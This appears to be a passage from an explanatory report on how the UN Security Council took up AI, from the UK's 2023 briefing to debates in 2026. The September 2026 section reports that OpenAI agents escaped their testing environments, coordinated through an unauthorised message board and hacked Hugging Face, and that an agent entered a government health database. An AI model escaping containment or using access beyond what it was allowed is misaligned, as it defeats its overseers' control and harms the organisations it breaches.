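França Danese of Brazil said that AI, unlike some other technologies with uses in war, had developed mostly for civilian purposes, and he expected its peaceful uses to have the greatest effects on society. He therefore thought it premature to see AI "primarily through a lens of international peace and security". He warned against concentrating discussion in the Council, which could "overly securitize" the subject, or treat it too much as a security threat. Because AI affected every part of life, he considered the General Assembly the best place for a structured, long-term discussion.

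AI's civilian origins do not settle whether it belongs in the Council. Security Council Report explains that the UN Charter's main rules on peace and security concern the effects of an act or event, whatever technology is involved. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it was not a military matter. França Danese did not claim that AI's civilian origins were decisive. He was certain that AI would spread to military uses, and wanted the Council to stay "vigilant and ready to respond" to incidents.

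The stronger part of Brazil's argument was about who gets a say. If the Council became the main forum for AI, a few military powers would set the terms for countries that wanted the technology for health or farming. A single briefing fell far short of making the Council that forum, and the General Assembly could still hold its own discussions. But the UK's choice of a briefing over an open debate made Brazil's concern harder to dismiss.

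Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, similarly said that drafting principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider UN membership had an equal stake in how the technology developed, and because limits on AI would be difficult to achieve without global consensus. His argument is persuasive for general rules, which depend on many governments and companies following them. He still encouraged the Council to do more on the use of digital technology in peacekeeping, and thanked the UK for holding the debate.

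### The case for a Council role

Cleverly's case depended on his claim that AI would affect the Council's work. That claim justified a discussion, since the Council can hardly ignore something that changes the conflicts and missions it already deals with. But it did not show that the Council should help to govern AI, and he moved very quickly from arguing for a discussion to arguing for a role in governance.

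Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, gave the most complete account of what the Council might do. She said it had a responsibility to "proactively monitor" AI and any threat it posed to peace, but should be guided by the General Assembly on the legal framework. She said the Council should also encourage the UN Secretariat and peace missions to use AI responsibly. A Swiss university was already helping with this by building a prototype tool for the UN's crisis centre to analyse information. Her division of work addresses most of what Brazil and Ghana had said, because the Council would watch for dangers and direct its own missions while all UN members wrote the rules.

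Malta and Albania wanted the Council to do more. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, said the Council had an "important anticipatory role" and should address threats in good time and "push for strong AI governance". Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, wanted countries to promote standards for responsible state behaviour, apply international law to AI and assess its risks, and said this gave the Council a role.

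It makes sense for the Council to look ahead when a technology changes quickly, and two articles of the Charter offer some support for doing so. Article 34 allows the Council to investigate a situation that might lead to international friction, and Article 39 allows it to determine that a threat to the peace exists. But both are easier to apply to a particular crisis than to AI in general. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that how AI bears on decisions under Article 39 has not been fully worked out, and that the Council's methods are suited to identifiable culprits, while attacks using AI may be hard to trace. It is harder still to justify having 15 members set general standards, and on that point Brazil and Ghana had the better argument.

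The NYU Center on International Cooperation also sees value in debates that end without a decision. It argues that when governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere, they contribute to customary international law, the rules that develop from what states do and accept as binding. França Danese used that phrase in the Council on 18 July, although he thought it the less suitable forum. Speeches are a slow and uncertain way to make law, but this is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the Council was merely talking.

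### China and the United States

The two leading AI powers accepted the Council as one place to discuss the subject. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American deputy ambassador, said the Council already had experience with "dual-use capabilities", technologies with civilian and military uses. He believed progress would come through the Council and other UN bodies, in formal and informal settings. The United States welcomed further Council discussions, including on "when and how to take action" if governments or armed groups misused AI. This went further than anything Cleverly had said about the Council's powers, though DeLaurentis proposed no particular measure.

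China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN as a whole. He suggested that the Council conduct in-depth studies of AI in conflicts and take measures to improve the UN's tools for keeping the peace. Of the members' proposals, the studies came closest to Zeng's working group. Zhang also reminded members that China had brought emerging technologies to the Council's attention in 2021, which would have made it hard for him to join Russia in objecting to the subject.

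China and the United States disagreed about other things. DeLaurentis said that no country should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Zhang wanted each country to govern AI according to its own conditions, and attacked "certain developed countries" for forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others. Neither named the other's country, but each was apparently referring to it. Zhang's complaint about clubs was awkward for Cleverly, who had just praised the G7's work on AI and announced a summit of his own.

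The members did not try to settle these disagreements. Polyanskiy was the last speaker, and the president then closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m. As the UK had planned, the Council adopted no resolution or statement.

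## From New York to Bletchley Park, and AI in the Council up to 2026

The summit that Cleverly had announced in New York was three and a half months away. Sunak appointed two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the senior official Jonathan Black, to lead the preparations. In September 2023 the government said the summit would deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and above all with misuse and loss of control. Cleverly had not discussed loss of control in the Council.

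### China's invitation

The UK could choose the summit's guests, though not the members of the Security Council, and the hardest choice was whether to invite China. On 30 August Cleverly became the first British Foreign Secretary to visit Beijing in five years, and met the Vice-President, Han Zheng, and the Foreign Minister, Wang Yi. On 19 September the government confirmed that it had invited China. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading AI nations.

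Some Conservatives disagreed. Liz Truss, who had first made Cleverly Foreign Secretary, wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw China's invitation. The invitation departed from Cleverly's technology strategy of March 2023, which had been about working with like-minded countries against authoritarian ones. It also partly addressed the Chinese ambassador's July complaint about exclusive clubs, at least for China.

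### What the summit agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The guests included Kamala Harris, the US Vice-President, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology. Guterres spoke at the summit, as he had at the Council meeting.

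On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which was not binding. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They undertook to identify shared risks, study them together, and develop policies suited to the level of risk, though the policies could differ between countries.

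On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed government testing of new models before and after release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute the same day to carry out such tests, and the United States announced one of its own. These steps were close to what Clark had asked governments for in July.

| | Security Council, 18 July | Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November |
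|---|---|---|
| Governments | The Council's 15 members | 28 countries and the EU, on the UK's invitation |
| Companies | One company co-founder among the briefers | Heads of leading AI companies alongside ministers |
| Main risks | Weapons, disinformation and nuclear stability; extinction, for some speakers | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control |
| Results | None | A declaration, plans for testing, a scientific report and more summits |

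Eight of the Council's 15 members signed the declaration: Brazil, China, France, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. Albania, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Mozambique and Russia did not. Of the three governments that had questioned the Council's role in July, Brazil was the only one to sign.

Russia's absence surely made agreement easier, but the UK still had to find wording that both China and the United States would accept, which it had not attempted in the Council. Agreement required a narrower subject, and the signatories agreed nothing on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear command, the two dangers Woodward had singled out before the Council meeting.

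South Korea, France and India hosted follow-up summits to Bletchley in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later briefed the Security Council twice.

### Cleverly after the summit

Eleven days later, on 13 November 2023, Sunak moved Cleverly to the Home Office and made David Cameron Foreign Secretary.

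As Home Secretary, Cleverly spoke about AI mainly as a threat to elections. In February 2024, before travelling to the United States to meet technology companies, he warned that criminals and people working for hostile states could use deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to interfere with that year's general election. He had also raised disinformation in the Council. He left office in July 2024, when Labour won the election.

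### The Council returns to AI

The United Arab Emirates and Albania, both still on the Council, raised disinformation at an informal Arria-formula meeting in December 2023. The British representative, Woodifield, said in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI* that speakers in July had shared this concern. The remark links the two meetings but does not show that one led to the other.

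AI might well have come back to the Council without the British meeting, because governments were talking about it much more in general. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main annual debate mentioned AI in 2026, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

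In October 2024, during Switzerland's presidency, the Council discussed scientific developments in general. All 15 members agreed a presidential statement on taking these developments into account more systematically, but they had not yet agreed a text on AI. Woodward told the meeting in *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves* that the Council "must remain ahead of emerging threats" and that advances in AI, neurotechnology and engineering biology could compound one another.

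The United States held the Council's next meeting devoted to AI on 19 December 2024. Unlike in July 2023, the host was the leading AI power. The United Nations listed the meeting as a signature event of the American presidency, under the same broad agenda item that the UK had used. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, and the experts were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki praised American leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records broad agreement on human oversight and on helping developing countries, but not on which forum should govern AI, and the Council adopted nothing.

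On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, presided over an open debate on AI, going further than the UK, which had held only a briefing. Heads of state and government from Poland, Portugal, the Netherlands, Fiji and Kyrgyzstan, among others, attended. The open debate partly met Brazil's earlier objection because more countries had a say, although they could not vote. Poland's president wanted the Council to lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, which was much more than Cleverly had asked of it.

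Speakers also tied AI to particular wars, which they had hardly done in 2023. Slovenia's president called Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine "testing grounds" for the military use of new technologies, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous munitions had been used in his country's recent fighting with India, and that AI shortened the time for decisions, leaving less room for diplomacy. He was not a neutral witness, but he made the kind of concrete argument that Russia had found missing from the UK's concept note. Bengio told the members that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design AI that reliably follows instructions.

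South Korea's debate also ended without an outcome. On 31 December, at the end of its two-year Council term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece, but it did not carry the Council's authority. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognising both AI's potential for peace and the risks of irresponsible use.

The UK held the Council presidency again in November 2024 and February 2026, but the Council's main meetings on AI took place under other countries' presidencies. Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026) thanked the UK for its February presidency in *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, Permanent Representative of Latvia*. The United States took over in March 2026 and opened its presidency with a meeting on children, technology and education in conflict, which First Lady Melania Trump chaired.

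### September 2026

The Council dealt with AI three times in September 2026. On 2 September members held an informal interactive dialogue, a private discussion that is not a formal meeting, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. On 11 September they marked 25 years since the 9/11 attacks with a briefing on terrorism, including militants' growing use of AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members were due to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, after tense talks over which groups to name and over new language on technology. The difficulty of agreeing on that language suggests that a whole text on AI would be even harder to negotiate.

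France then used its presidency to hold a ministerial briefing on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Zeng and Guterres had warned in July 2023 that such risks could arise in the future, but by 2026 there were incidents to discuss. That July, AI agents built by OpenAI got out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

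These incidents gave France a firmer basis for involving the Council than the UK had in 2023, though a breach of a company or a health database falls far short of war. France also argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise available to more people, which would bring AI into an area where the Council already works.

Four experts spoke, three of them heads of AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio, now co-chair of a new UN scientific panel on AI, was the fourth. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each proposed:

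- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share warnings
- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify that countries kept their commitments
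- Delangue wanted companies to disclose full records of what their agents had done, and wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries did not control it

All four wanted better incident reporting, which makes it the most promising idea to come out of the meeting. They differed on the risks. Bengio and Amodei warned about loss of control, while Delangue thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and criticised science-fiction imagery that frightened the public. His remedy suited his company, whose business is open AI models, just as common standards may suit companies large enough to meet them.

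Governments could do most of this without the Security Council. The ban Amodei proposed on AI-assisted biological weapons was the closest to the Council's powers. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from groups such as terrorists, and a similar resolution on AI is at least imaginable. All five permanent members would have to support it or abstain. Neither Xinhua nor the Center on International Cooperation reported that the Council adopted anything on 23 September.

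### How four governments' positions developed

The United States changed its position the most. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador welcomed more Council discussions of AI, including on when to act against misuse. In September 2025, under President Trump, its representative said the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, and called "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The United States objected to the UN acquiring authority over AI, but it still took part in the Council's meetings and agreed separately with China on a way to handle AI incidents.

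China's position stayed consistent from 2023 to 2026. In July 2023 its ambassador warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported, and supported a central role for the UN. In 2025 its vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu called for consensus on global governance of AI. In 2026 Ambassador Fu Cong asked for closer international cooperation and equal attention to development and security, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. As the United States moved away, China became the more willing of the two larger AI powers to discuss global rules at the UN.

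Russia still insisted on national control but seems to have dropped, or at least muted, the doubts it raised in 2023 about the link between AI and international security. In 2025 its representative in effect made that link himself, saying that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries and so lead to "new conflicts". In December 2024 Russia accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance, much as it had in 2023. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, that each state should decide on the controls for itself, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Shang and Tan mention no new objection to discussing AI in the Council.

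British ministers became more specific about the dangers. In his September 2025 speech *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Lammy, the Labour government's Deputy Prime Minister, reminded the Council that the UK had "first brought artificial intelligence to this Council", echoing Cleverly's broad claim. He warned of new chemical and biological weapons, miscalculation and unintended escalation, and said that superintelligence was "on the horizon". His answer was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and building it safely into society. In September 2026 the Foreign Secretary put more weight on regulation, saying that people would get AI's full benefits only if governments made sure that it was safe, that companies were open about it and that countries could guard against accidents.

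The UK also kept pursuing AI diplomacy outside the UN, as it had in 2023. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, said the Bletchley summit was one reason Britain was well placed to bring countries together on AI, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister that year, planned to pursue AI through the G20 group of large economies, whose leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. The UK government announced this in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), alongside a defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The two aims may conflict. Stan (2026) pointed out in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects the global rules that Burnham wants the G20 to discuss.

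### Aware but not equipped

Two studies published in 2026 assessed what these meetings had achieved. In March, Security Council Report concluded that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose". It found that technology already affected much of the Council's regular work, including sanctions, peacekeeping and counter-terrorism, but that divisions among members, particularly the permanent five, had limited agreement on formal texts. It considered the question now to be less whether the subject belonged in the Council than how to deal with it consistently. It also wanted the Council to anticipate dangers, because some might become fully visible only when a technology was widely used and harder to contain.

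In September the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the study also titled *Aware but Unwired*, reached much the same verdict. It described five gaps:

- the Council has no regular source of technical expertise on the risks of AI
- it does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries
- its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm
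- it has not worked out when AI creates a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter
- it has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions

More meetings like those of 2023, 2025 and 2026 would do little to close most of these gaps. A minister or chief executive who speaks for a few minutes does not give the Council lasting expertise, and a debate on AI in general does not change how members discuss Sudan or Ukraine. The Center thought a new formal body was unrealistic because the permanent members would not agree to it. It recommended adapting existing arrangements through regular briefings and better use of the Council's experts. It expected less resistance to using AI in peacekeeping and prevention than to regulating military AI, which permanent members are developing.

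Security Council Report had recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, and a group of that kind first met on 18 November 2026. It resembles the working group that Zeng proposed in July 2023, but it is informal and covers technology as a whole. If it meets regularly, it could help with the lack of expertise, but it cannot take decisions for the Council.

Six days later, during Latvia's presidency, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, which covered AI alongside drones and other technologies. Guterres warned of AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries, including for the minerals, water and energy that AI needs. In 2023 he had asked for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. With that year nearly over, he was still asking governments to start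 negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A push by around 100 countries to begin such negotiations had fallen short in Geneva the week before the debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Xinhua reported no decision by the Council.

### The new bodies came from the General Assembly

After 2023, governments created new UN bodies on AI chiefly through the General Assembly, where Brazil had said the long-term discussion belonged. The advisory board that Guterres had promised in July 2023 began work that October. In its final report, published in September 2024, the board recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. That month, at the Summit of the Future, UN members agreed to set up both, and the General Assembly did so in August 2025.

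The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research so that all countries can work from the same evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every UN member take part in the discussion. Guterres helped open the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, the day after South Korea's debate in the Council. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, treats the two events as part of one large UN effort on AI.

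The panel has already been useful to the Council. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack, and its co-chair briefed the Council within days. Switzerland had suggested roughly this division of labour in 2023.

The General Assembly has also set up recurring discussions of military AI, following a resolution of December 2024. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in 2026, and by November it was promoting the centre's first six months of work (UNIDIR, 2026).

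None of these bodies can inspect an AI company or enforce a rule. Guterres put three models to the Council in July 2023, including the climate panel and the nuclear agency. Governments have built something like the first of these two, but not the second. On 24 November 2026 he was still calling for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI, with "credible and independent oversight".
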